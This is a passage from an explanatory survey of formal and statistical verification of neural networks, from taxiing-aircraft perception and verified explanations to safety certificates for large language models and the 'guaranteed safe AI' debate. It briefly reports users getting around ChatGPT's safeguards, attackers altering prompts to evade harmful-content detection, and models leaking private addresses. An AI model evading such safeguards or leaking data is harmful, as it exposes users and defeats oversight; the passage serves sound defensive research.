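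Even a network that meets the contract on 90 percent of its estimates is far from sound, because the proof requires every estimate to comply. At ten estimates per second, the network would break the contract about once a second. One bad estimate will rarely push a car out of its lane, but the proof doesn't cover what happens after it. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the percentage as the probability that the car is safe, because they sampled conditions uniformly and the conditions in real driving aren't uniformly distributed.

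More recent work has kept this division between proof and measurement. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) reverses the contract, starting from an estimate and bounding the true states that could have produced it. This suits a controller, which has the estimate but not the true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports that researchers have built contracts for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove that the whole system is safe. It still uses data to check whether a contract matches the real perception system, because that system depends on the environment in ways too complex to prove anything about.

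### Generated images

Some researchers keep the network in the proof and replace only the camera. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes how a generator network, like the one in the VNN-COMP distance problems, can replace the camera by generating images from the system's state. The generator and controller together form a single network with only a few inputs, which closed-loop reachability tools can analyse.

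*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applies this to an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. The analysis guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large region of starting positions, but again only for images that the generator approximates.

A generator therefore needs its own evidence, and realistic pictures aren't enough, because one perfect image for each position may look excellent but leave out nearly everything a camera could record. The same paper introduces a "recall" score to address this, and the score rose from one generator to a better one. A higher score makes the guarantee more relevant, but it is still measured on a collection of images.

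In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) use geometric transformations instead of a learned generator to describe how the image changes with the system's state. They calculate bounds on the result and prove them sound, so the reachable sets contain every state the modelled system can reach. The proof does not establish that real images change as the transformations predict. A geometric formula is easier to inspect than a generator's weights, but it covers only the effects that someone has included.

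### Measured error rates

If a network sometimes makes large errors, any contract that covers all of them may be too loose for a proof. An engineer can instead ask how likely the errors are to cause an accident. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. The system's network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line.

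They divided the distances into five categories and the headings into three, and compared TaxiNet's answers with the truth on 11,108 images. These are the counts for heading:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 67.5% |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 95.7% |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 51.6% |

Each row becomes a set of probabilities. For example, when the aircraft is heading straight, the model draws "left" with probability 2,139/7,035, or 0.304. The controller acts on the result, a simple model of the aircraft gives its next position, and the process repeats. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. PRISM, a tool for analysing such models, calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than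 35 degrees. The calculation took less than 0.1 seconds for a run of 30 steps, because the model's size doesn't depend on the size of the network or the image.

According to the published numbers, an aircraft that starts on the centre line, heading straight, wrongly turns right with probability 0.266, usually because TaxiNet reads its heading as left. It is then to the right of the line and heading right. With probability 0.037, further misreadings make it turn right again, which in this coarse model takes it past 35 degrees. The probability of this sequence is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1 percent.

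Multiplying these numbers assumes that one misreading doesn't make the next more likely. Suppose the chance of a misreading is 0.1. The probability of two in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if the errors are independent, but 0.1 if the second always follows the first. Consecutive camera images are very similar, and glare on a wet taxiway can last for many of them. If the glare that caused the first wrong turn always caused the second, the aircraft's risk in the example would be 27 percent instead of 1 percent. The table of errors counts images one at a time, so it doesn't show whether errors are dependent.

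Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time check. It recognises images on which a large error is likely, using rules about TaxiNet's internal units that were mined with Gopinath and colleagues' method. About 82 percent of the images passed the check, and the accuracy for heading on these was 76 percent, compared with 70 percent without the check. If an image fails, the system takes another, and in the published model it aborts after ten failures in a row.

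In the PRISM analysis, the check lowered the risk of an accident, and the system very rarely aborted. The lower risk is plausible because the answers are more accurate. The low abort rate depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. Ten independent failures have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, about 3 in 100 million, but in fog the first failure might make the other nine almost certain. Stopping is presumably safer than continuing, so more frequent aborts would mainly make the system less useful.

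The probabilities are also estimates from a limited sample. The table contains no image in which TaxiNet classified "left" as "right", so the model assigns this mistake a probability of zero. But 2,101 images are only enough to establish, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 0.14 percent. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the risk of an accident, but they ignored transitions that never occurred in the data, and the calculation was too slow for runs of more than four steps.

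Treating a range of conditions as one state introduces another error. Suppose an object detector notices an obstacle 99 percent of the time at 10 metres and 81 percent of the time at 20 metres. A model that treats everything between 10 and 20 metres as one state might use the average, 90 percent, which is too optimistic for a car 20 metres from the obstacle. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore replace each probability with an interval wide enough to allow for both the limited sample and the variation within each state. They estimate that variation by fitting a curve to the data.

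They prove that, with high probability, the resulting model never underestimates the risk. They tested it in a driving simulator on an emergency braking system that used the object detector YOLO11, and its estimates were cautious while those of simpler models were not. However, the intervals don't solve the problem of repeated errors. If the interval for the probability of a misreading is 0.08 to 0.12, it doesn't allow for a second misreading that is certain to follow the first.

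### When conditions change

Fog affects these guarantees differently. The proof that a car stays in its lane if every estimate meets the contract remains correct in fog, because it is an if-then statement about the controller and the car. Only the evidence that the network meets the contract becomes out of date. The accident probability for the taxiing aircraft is calculated from the measured error rates, so it may be wrong in fog. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the images come from one fixed distribution and that their sample represents it.

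*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds an abstraction from sample runs and uses it to derive a guarantee. It then separately checks that guarantee against data from the setting where the system will operate. This check can reveal that an airport has different lighting from the one in the original sample, but not how the system will behave in weather that neither sample contains.

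Updating the analysis is relatively easy when the evidence is out of date or the network has been retrained. Engineers can run the network on new images, fill in a new table of errors and repeat PRISM's calculation, which takes a fraction of a second. Collecting the images takes much longer, since each one needs a reliable record of the aircraft's true position. The images must include some taken in fog before the system can be trusted in those conditions.

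## Can an explanation of a model make proofs about it easier?

In 2016, Seshia and colleagues hoped that learned components would come with explanations that a verifier could use. Suppose a network brakes because the distance ahead is below 20 metres, and outputs this reason in a logical language. An engineer could then use that rule in a proof in place of thousands of weights. Machine-learning researchers had long studied a similar idea called explanation-based generalisation. But as with any abstraction, the rule has to be true of the network, and most explanations come without evidence that they are.

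Popular tools such as LIME and Anchors aim to give people a plausible reason for a model's answer. LIME fits a simple model to the network's answers near one input. Anchors divides an image into segments and picks those that seem sufficient for the answer. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) tested Anchors in *VeriX* by keeping the chosen segments and overlaying other images on the rest, 1,000 times per explanation. The network's answer stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 handwritten digits and 15 of 100 traffic signs. The network classified one altered "keep right" sign as "yield" with 99.92 percent confidence. A proof that relied on such an explanation could reach a false conclusion, even if the explanation looked convincing.

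### Features that settle one decision

VeriX produces explanations with a proved property. Given an input x, it chooses a set A of features, such as pixels, that guarantee the answer as long as they keep their values. For every input x′:

if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for each i in A, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every other i, then the answer at x′ is the same as at x.

If A is empty, this is ordinary local robustness. If A contains every feature, the statement is trivially true, so VeriX tries to make A small. It frees one feature at a time, and a verifier checks whether any permitted change to the freed features can alter the answer. The feature stays free if none can, and goes into A if the verifier finds a counterexample.

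For example, suppose three sensors report readings x₁, x₂ and x₃, each between 0 and 1, and a network brakes if 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 1.5. All three readings are 1, so the network brakes. Let ε be 1, so that a freed reading can take any value in its range.

- With x₁ free, the sum is at least 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The network still brakes, so x₁ stays free.
- With x₂ free as well, the sum can fall to 1. The counterexample is (0, 0, 1), so x₂ goes into A.
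- With x₁ and x₃ free, the sum can again fall to 1, at (0, 1, 0), so x₃ goes into A.

The explanation is "x₂ and x₃ are both 1". If VeriX went through the features in the opposite order, it would free x₃ and x₂ and keep only x₁, because 2x₁ alone is 2. Both explanations need all their features, but the second is half the size of the first. Finding the smallest explanation can require searching exponentially many candidates. VeriX instead starts with the features that affect the network's confidence least when changed individually, which leads to the shorter explanation in this example.

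The longer explanation leaves out x₁, the most influential of the three inputs, so a feature's absence from an explanation doesn't show that the network ignores it. If an explanation of a skin diagnosis mentions only the lesion, it proves that permitted changes in skin tone can't alter that diagnosis while the lesion stays the same. The model may still treat other patients differently because of their skin tone.

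The method calls the verifier once per feature, or 784 times for an MNIST digit, and each call may be a hard problem. Wu and colleagues compared the average size of explanations, and the average time taken to compute them, for MNIST and for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs.

| Method | Pixels, MNIST | Time, MNIST | Pixels, GTSRB | Time, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, least sensitive pixels first | 180.6 | 175 s | 357.0 | 854 s |
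| VeriX, random order | 294.2 | 157 s | 383.5 | 814 s |
| VeriX, least sensitive first, with an incomplete verifier | 330.8 | 106 s | 385.2 | 858 s |
| Anchors | 494.9 | 13 s | 557.7 | 26 s |
| LIME | 432.8 | 9 s | 452.9 | 8 s |

When an incomplete verifier can't settle a question about a pixel, VeriX puts that pixel into A. The explanation is still correct but larger than necessary.

Explanation sizes aren't directly comparable between tools, because VeriX allowed each free pixel to change by only 5 percent on MNIST and 0.5 percent on GTSRB, while Anchors is supposed to work even with a completely different background. Size also depends heavily on ε, the change allowed per pixel. For one image of a 0, no change of up to 1 percent could alter the answer, so the explanation at that setting contained no pixels.

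*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) speeds up the method by freeing half of the remaining features at once and splitting the group only if the check fails. This takes only two checks if no feature matters, but more than going one by one if all of them do. This search and a better order for checking the rival labels together reduced the time on MNIST by 90 percent. Using bounds to calculate each pixel's influence also made the GTSRB explanations 38 percent smaller. The size of an explanation helped to identify wrong answers and inputs unlike the training data.

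These explanations show what a network relies on. For an aircraft on a taxiway, VeriX found that the network used an apparently empty area at the bottom of the image, presumably to detect whether the centre line was there. But the explanations don't make a proof about the whole system much easier. Each one applies only if every pixel in A keeps its exact value, and a camera will hardly ever record the same 181 values again. Each explanation also takes hundreds of proofs to produce.

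### Circuits with guarantees

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe performs a particular task. Finding circuits is a central aim of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts that people can understand. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing the rest of the network at constant values, such as zero or an average, and comparing the circuit's output with the full network's on sample inputs.

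Such a test can miss errors very close to the samples. For example, consider a network that computes y = h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and a circuit that keeps h₁ but fixes h₂ at zero. At the sample (0.55, 0.45), both return 0.1. Changing each input by 0.1 can give (0.45, 0.55), where the network still returns 0.1 but the circuit returns 0. With a tolerance of 0.05, the circuit passes the test at the sample even though its error at this nearby point is too large.

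*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces the samples with two guarantees. A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within δ of the network's for every input within a set distance of some examples. It is patching-robust if its output stays that close on the examples themselves when the rest of the network is set to any values it could produce on inputs from a chosen region.

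To check the first guarantee, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the two outputs. To check the second, they give the network a separate input and use its values for the parts missing from the circuit.

The search starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the guarantee still holds. The search can stop too early. If one unit adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing either one changes the output, but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search avoids this problem if adding components never makes a valid circuit invalid. They show that this condition holds when the circuit has to satisfy both guarantees, the region for patching includes the region for inputs, and every mixture of values that the components can reach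 counts as reachable. A slower method gives a lower limit on the size of any valid circuit. Some of the circuits they found matched this limit, so no smaller valid circuit exists in those cases.

They tested the search on small image networks of the kind used in verification competitions. A component is a single unit for MNIST and a whole convolutional filter for the other datasets. These are the averages for input robustness:

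| Data | Components, found by sampling | Sampled circuits that met the guarantee | Components, found with proofs | Time with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The circuits found with proofs all meet the guarantee by construction, and the guarantee adds only about one to three components. Finding these circuits takes far longer than sampling, which needed less than a third of a second on average. For patching robustness, between 33 and 63 percent of the circuits found with zeros or averages met the guarantee, and the proved circuits were about the same size.

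A circuit with a proved tolerance δ can serve as an abstraction of the network. If δ is 0.1 and the circuit's output never exceeds 1.4 in some region, the network's output never exceeds 1.5 there. Proving this about the circuit may be easier than proving it about the network. But finding the circuit already required many proofs about a combined network up to twice the original size, so this saves work only if engineers want to prove many properties over the same inputs. Hadad and colleagues did not test this. Their guarantees also don't describe what a circuit does, so people still have to work that out.

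### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much a human explanation of a model shortened a proof about it. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The goal was to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible sequences of four numbers.

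Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain program never returns more than a model's true accuracy, whatever the model's weights. The second is a record of running that program on the actual weights. The record makes up nearly the whole proof, so the number of arithmetic operations in the run is a good measure of the proof's length.

The brute-force program runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences. It gives the exact accuracy, 99.92 percent on average, but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. Adding one more number to each sequence would make the proof more than 64 times as long.

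Some knowledge of the architecture makes the proof much shorter. These transformers have a single attention layer, which takes a weighted average of information about the numbers in the sequence. Gross and colleagues prove that the model is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences, which contain at most three different numbers from the original (the largest, the last and one other). For (40, 10, 20, 5), these include (40, 10, 10, 5) and (40, 20, 20, 5). The program therefore has to consider roughly 64³ combinations instead of 64⁴.

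Further reductions in computation depend on what the models learned. In all 151 models, raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. For (3, 20, 21, 7), the model gives 21 about 77 percent of its attention and 20 nearly all the rest. It then copies each number in proportion to the attention that number receives, so 21 gets the highest score. Since small numbers receive so little attention, the program can group them and assume the worst case for the whole group. It can also replace the table of attention values with a simple rule based on size.

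| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Use sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also replace the attention table with a simple rule | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The last column counts the values the program still has to look up because the explanation doesn't predict them. For brute force, this is one score for each of the 64 possible answers to each sequence.

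The models are equally accurate in every row, so the lower percentages come entirely from looser proofs. As in interval arithmetic, the program takes the worst case of each part of a model separately, even when two parts depend on the same number in the sequence. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by first moving the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other. Without this step, the bound drops from 70.2 percent to 34.9 percent.

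Most of the saving comes from using the simpler sequences, which relies mainly on facts about this type of transformer rather than on understanding the trained weights. This step made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the bound by less than five points. Grouping the small numbers, which relies on the learned mechanism, made the proof only another 16 times shorter and lowered the bound by 25 points. The simple attention rule would save work with a larger vocabulary, but saved none here.

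Small unexplained errors were the main obstacle to shorter proofs. The attention table is a product of several matrices, each of which is close to a simpler one. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they had to allow for the worst combination of the remaining errors. That worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. Similarly, 1,000 errors of 0.01 with unknown signs could total 10 in the worst case, but if the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.3.

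The program could multiply out the matrices and confirm that the errors mostly cancel, but the simplification was meant to avoid this work. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel. If so, even a very good explanation won't lead to a short proof. They suggest settling for arguments about the typical case, which would no longer give a guarantee.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

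Researchers could also use compact proofs to judge explanations. A better explanation should give a tighter bound for the same amount of work, or the same bound with less work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. Gross and colleagues found some support for the link between better explanations and tighter bounds among their 151 models. For proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter when a model's attention table was closer to the simple rule. But even for the type of proof with the clearest trend, closeness to the rule explained only about 41 percent of the variation in tightness.

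Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, which two teams had explained differently. Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had overlooked and wrote a program that uses it to build an idealised network. For each pair of rearrangements, the program calculates the right answer's lead in the idealised network and the most that the real network could differ from it. If the lead is larger than any difference could overturn, the real network's answer is right. A false explanation can only weaken the bound, because the program checks the explanation against the weights.

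Using the new explanation, Wu and colleagues proved that 45 percent of the models were at least 95 percent accurate, in a third of the time brute force takes. They couldn't obtain a useful bound with the two earlier explanations. This is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete, but a failed proof is harder to interpret. The earlier explanations may be inadequate, or there may be a better way to use them that nobody has found. Proof length depends on the skill of the person writing the proof as well as on the explanation.

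*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes a different measure, the length of the explanation's own description. This requires no proof, but the paper acknowledges that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, so they are a poor model of human readers.

The tasks in these experiments also define a right answer for every input. So does the task in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), which explains how networks do clock arithmetic, such as 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Pedestrian detection has no such definition. People could instead prove a bound on a detector's accuracy over a fixed set of labelled images, but they can already measure that accuracy by running the detector. A short proof would save computing time but wouldn't cover any new images.

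People wrote each of these proofs by hand for a particular task, which limits the method to small models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to automate the process with a crosscoder, a second network that reconstructs the activity of many layers from one list of features. The proof bounds the reconstruction error layer by layer, much as Murray's certifier bounds rounding errors. Each layer can magnify the previous layer's error and adds its own, so the bound can grow quickly. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the crosscoder method gave useful bounds for individual layers but not for the whole model.

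Part of the new error arises because several features affect the same unit. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each unit, a crosscoder trained to avoid this overlap preserved about 60 percent of a layer's performance, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary one. The proof for the whole model is not yet feasible, but Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, have bounded the reconstruction error for single layers of GPT-2.

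## What can be proved about large language models?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. These models are far too large for today's verifiers. Faster verifiers would remove that obstacle, but a proof also needs a formal definition of the property being proved, and nobody has one for the properties that matter most, such as harmlessness.

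### Size

VGG-16, the largest network in the verification competitions, has 138 million parameters. The largest language models with publicly downloadable weights have about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many. VGG-16 is also an older kind of image classifier, whereas current language models are transformers. The competitions include two Vision Transformers, but these have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and verifiers check them only for local robustness.

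Useful bounds for transformers that write text so far cover only single layers. Examples include bounds on the reconstruction error in GPT-2 and in a story-writing model with 33 million parameters.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that even a language model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, defends formal methods against several of the talk's criticisms but largely agrees with this one. Hatfield-Dodds also says that proofs about real numbers would be irrelevant to models that run in floating point. That claim is too strong for small networks in single precision, where Murray found no false certificates at the standard test distances. The gap between real and floating-point arithmetic is a more serious concern for language models,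 which usually run in half precision or lower.

### Attention and long inputs

Attention is the operation in a transformer that combines information from different tokens. For each token, the model computes a score sᵢ for every token it can look at, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of the values those tokens carry. The weights come from the softmax function:

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)).

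Attention weights always add up to 1, but a verifier that bounds each weight separately ignores this constraint. Suppose every score lies between −1 and 1 and every token has the value 1. The weighted average is then exactly 1. With two tokens, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88, so separate bounds only show that the average is between 0.24 and 1.76. With 1,000 tokens, they only show that it is between 0.14 and 7.3. Longer inputs therefore make the bounds looser even when the true output doesn't change.

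A better method bounds the whole average at once. If the values are fixed, the average is largest when the scores for the large values are at their upper limits and those for the small values are at their lower limits, so a verifier can find the maximum by checking a limited number of combinations of these limits. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) obtains tighter bounds for transformers by optimising the softmax exactly.

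In a real transformer, the scores and the values both depend on the input, so the verifier also has to bound products of uncertain numbers. If two numbers lie between −1 and 1 and are always equal, their product is never negative, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1. Such errors carry over from each layer to the next, and large models have dozens of layers. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each layer also has to score up to a million pairs of tokens many times.

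*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) uses abstraction instead, replacing the transformer with an automaton whose transitions have numerical weights. As with any abstraction, a proof about the automaton applies to the transformer only if the automaton is a sound replacement.

### No formula for "harmless"

If a verifier could handle a trillion parameters, researchers would probably start with local robustness for text. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) applies this specification to sentences, with each word represented by a row of numbers. If a synonym's numbers lie within the permitted distance ε of the original word's, the proof covers replacing the word with that synonym. But words with opposite meanings often have similar numbers too, so if ε is large enough, the specification may require a film-review classifier to give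 "a good film" and "a bad film" the same label.

A chatbot's output has no label that a specification could require to stay the same. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world. For example, "Take two tablets" may help one patient but injure another who has liver disease. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

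Some output conditions are easy to write, such as "the response contains no email address from a given list." A program can check this, but it would miss an address that the model spells out in words.

### Guarantees over a distribution of prompts

Researchers have therefore mostly certified something weaker than a property of every input. They define a distribution D of prompts, draw a sample from it, and bound the failure rate. The result has the form:

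with confidence 1 − δ, a response to a prompt drawn from D violates the property with probability at most ε.

One example property in *Lumos* (2025) is that a model's response is safe with probability at least 0.99 over a distribution of prompts designed to elicit harm. The certifier draws prompts independently from the distribution, counts the safe responses, and computes a confidence interval for this probability using the Clopper–Pearson method, which is valid for any sample size.

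Suppose a model answers 300 independent prompts without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is about 5 percent at p = 0.0099 and smaller for any higher rate. Testers can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require about three million prompts without a failure.

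The bound allows for a lot of harm if many people use the model. At a million prompts a day, a failure rate of 1 percent means 10,000 failures a day. The bound also depends on how accurately a person or program judges the responses. If an automated judge misses half of the harmful responses, 300 apparent successes only show that the true rate is below about 2 percent.

The bound also does not apply to prompts from a different distribution. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) demonstrates this with models that state how confident they are. A system accepts the model's answer if the confidence is above a threshold and otherwise defers, for instance to a person. The goal was to keep the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones below 20 percent. The procedure certified a threshold for only three combinations of model and question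 set, and for none when the limit was 10 percent. The best result was for Qwen2.5-14B on the science questions of ARC, where the system accepted 99.8 percent of the answers and 8.1 percent of those were wrong.

The researchers then applied the thresholds chosen on ARC, unchanged, to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the limit, with error rates from 21.3 to 50.6 percent. An attacker can cause an even larger shift by choosing prompts from the small fraction that fail.

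### Bounds for a single prompt

A language model normally picks each token at random according to probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer once and a harmful one the next time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the probability of a harmful answer can't be computed exactly because there are too many possible answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Plain sampling usually finds no harmful answer from a model trained to avoid them, so it gives a lower bound of zero. The paper's method raises this bound by steering the model towards harmful answers. The bound is still valid because the unsteered model's probabilities are known. If the search finds a harmful answer to which the unsteered model gives a probability of one in a million, the probability of a harmful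 answer is at least one in a million.

*BEAVER* (2025) combines bounds for single prompts with sampling over prompts. The bounds for each prompt are deterministic. For example, suppose a program has examined answers with a total probability of 0.72, including answers that leak an address with a total probability of 0.12. The chance of a leak is then between 0.12 and 0.40, because anywhere from none to all of the remaining 0.28 could be answers that leak an address.

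In a study of privacy, researchers counted a prompt as risky if the model would output an address from the leaked Enron data with a probability of more than 10 percent. They tested five models on 300 prompts drawn from a distribution of adversarial contexts. For every model, they found with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of the distribution was risky. The confidence intervals for the five models overlapped, so the study doesn't show that any model leaks less than the others. A certified lower bound on failures like this one is useful to a company deciding whether to deploy a model.

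### Attacks of limited size

Another kind of certificate covers every attack of a certain size on one prompt. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses randomised smoothing to show that a system will still detect a harmful prompt after an attacker has changed part of it or added text at the end. The system alters the prompt at random many times and counts how many of the altered versions it detects as harmful.

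For example, suppose each random alteration hides each word independently with a probability of 0.9. If an attacker changes one word, 90 percent of the altered copies hide that word and are unaffected. The attack can therefore lower the detection rate by at most 10 percentage points, whatever the new word is. Changing ten words can lower it by up to 65 points, so the guarantee weakens quickly.

The certificate needs no bounds on attention and works for a model of any size, but it takes a lot of computation. The researchers used a million samples for each of 50 harmful prompts, and the full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight GPUs. Each certificate has its own 1 percent chance of error, and the researchers don't claim 99 percent confidence for all 50 at once.

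### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including Seshia, Russell and Wing, want much stronger assurances for AI systems that could do serious damage. They argue that testing can't provide these, because testers may miss a failure. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Dalrymple's group proposes three components. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that world model.

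These correspond to E, Φ and the verifier in the programme of 2016. The guarantee can be a proof that no violation is possible or an upper bound on the probability of one. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
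| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models from science | Rules in ordinary language that an AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for a few manageable properties | Randomised tests from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logical rules that rely on neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
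| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI assembles from parts audited by people | The same search, also using internal states |
| 6 | – | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | Inference that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Level 6 combined with the search of level 5 |
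| 8 | – | – | Level 7 with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to follow |

One framework that ranks verifiers by level requires level 8 or above for strong guarantees. The statistical certificates for language models bound a failure rate with high confidence, but they have no world model, so they cover only the model's responses, not what happens after someone acts on them.

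### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that mathematical proofs are about symbols, while the threats are physical. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The proof showed that certain bugs would not make the software fail, but not that the rover would land. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

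Proving guarantees about biology is even harder. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest guarantees for DNA synthesis machines, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell. Simulating a human body would also require detailed data about its initial state, and a map of one millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes.

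Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies that a world model can be sound without being precise. Predicting only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees may be enough. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, one could check that none of its proteins lets it enter a human cell. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies. It wouldn't require simulating a human body, but it would require reliable predictions of how proteins interact. Ammann concedes that the wider plan for biological defence is too hard for current capabilities.

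Steve Omohundro, another co-author, gives a simpler answer in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board could list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably reject all others. This specification is much more realistic, but the board alone would have to decide which sequences are harmful.

Dalrymple and colleagues also consider errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, a proof for n steps still holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, that is 90 percent after 100 steps but only 37 percent after 1,000. They add that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must itself have a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. But such a system's model only has to be right about the plan it carries out, so it may not be good enough for a safety proof, which has to cover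 every plan.

### Weak or late guarantees

Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Ammann answers that short periods can be enough if a simpler backup controller is available. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still recover the system after the next few steps, and the system switches to the backup while recovery is still possible. A monitor would also check whether observations still fit the world model.

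Hatfield-Dodds likes the monitor but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This objection is unfair because every verification theorem has assumptions, and a monitor can detect when some of them fail, as Seshia and colleagues proposed in 2016. But the objection does show that "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name for a guarantee with conditions.

Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but sees little evidence that it will help with models and specifications before dangerous systems arrive. Ammann expects people to have AI assistants draft models and then audit the drafts, much as programmers already do with code. The progress in mathematics since then supports their shared view that AI will help with proofs, but it is less useful for judging whether a model of a power grid or a supply chain is accurate.

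Dickson also points out that someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether a proof applies to the system that is answering. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which users would also have to trust.

The two sides disagree less about language models than about the proposal as a whole. Ammann says the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be specified formally. He recommends the approach for well-understood domains such as electricity grids. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates limit the proposal to such domains when they argue that it is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. This is a fair criticism of the case for the proposal, but it doesn't show that a verified controller for a power grid is impossible or useless.

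### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

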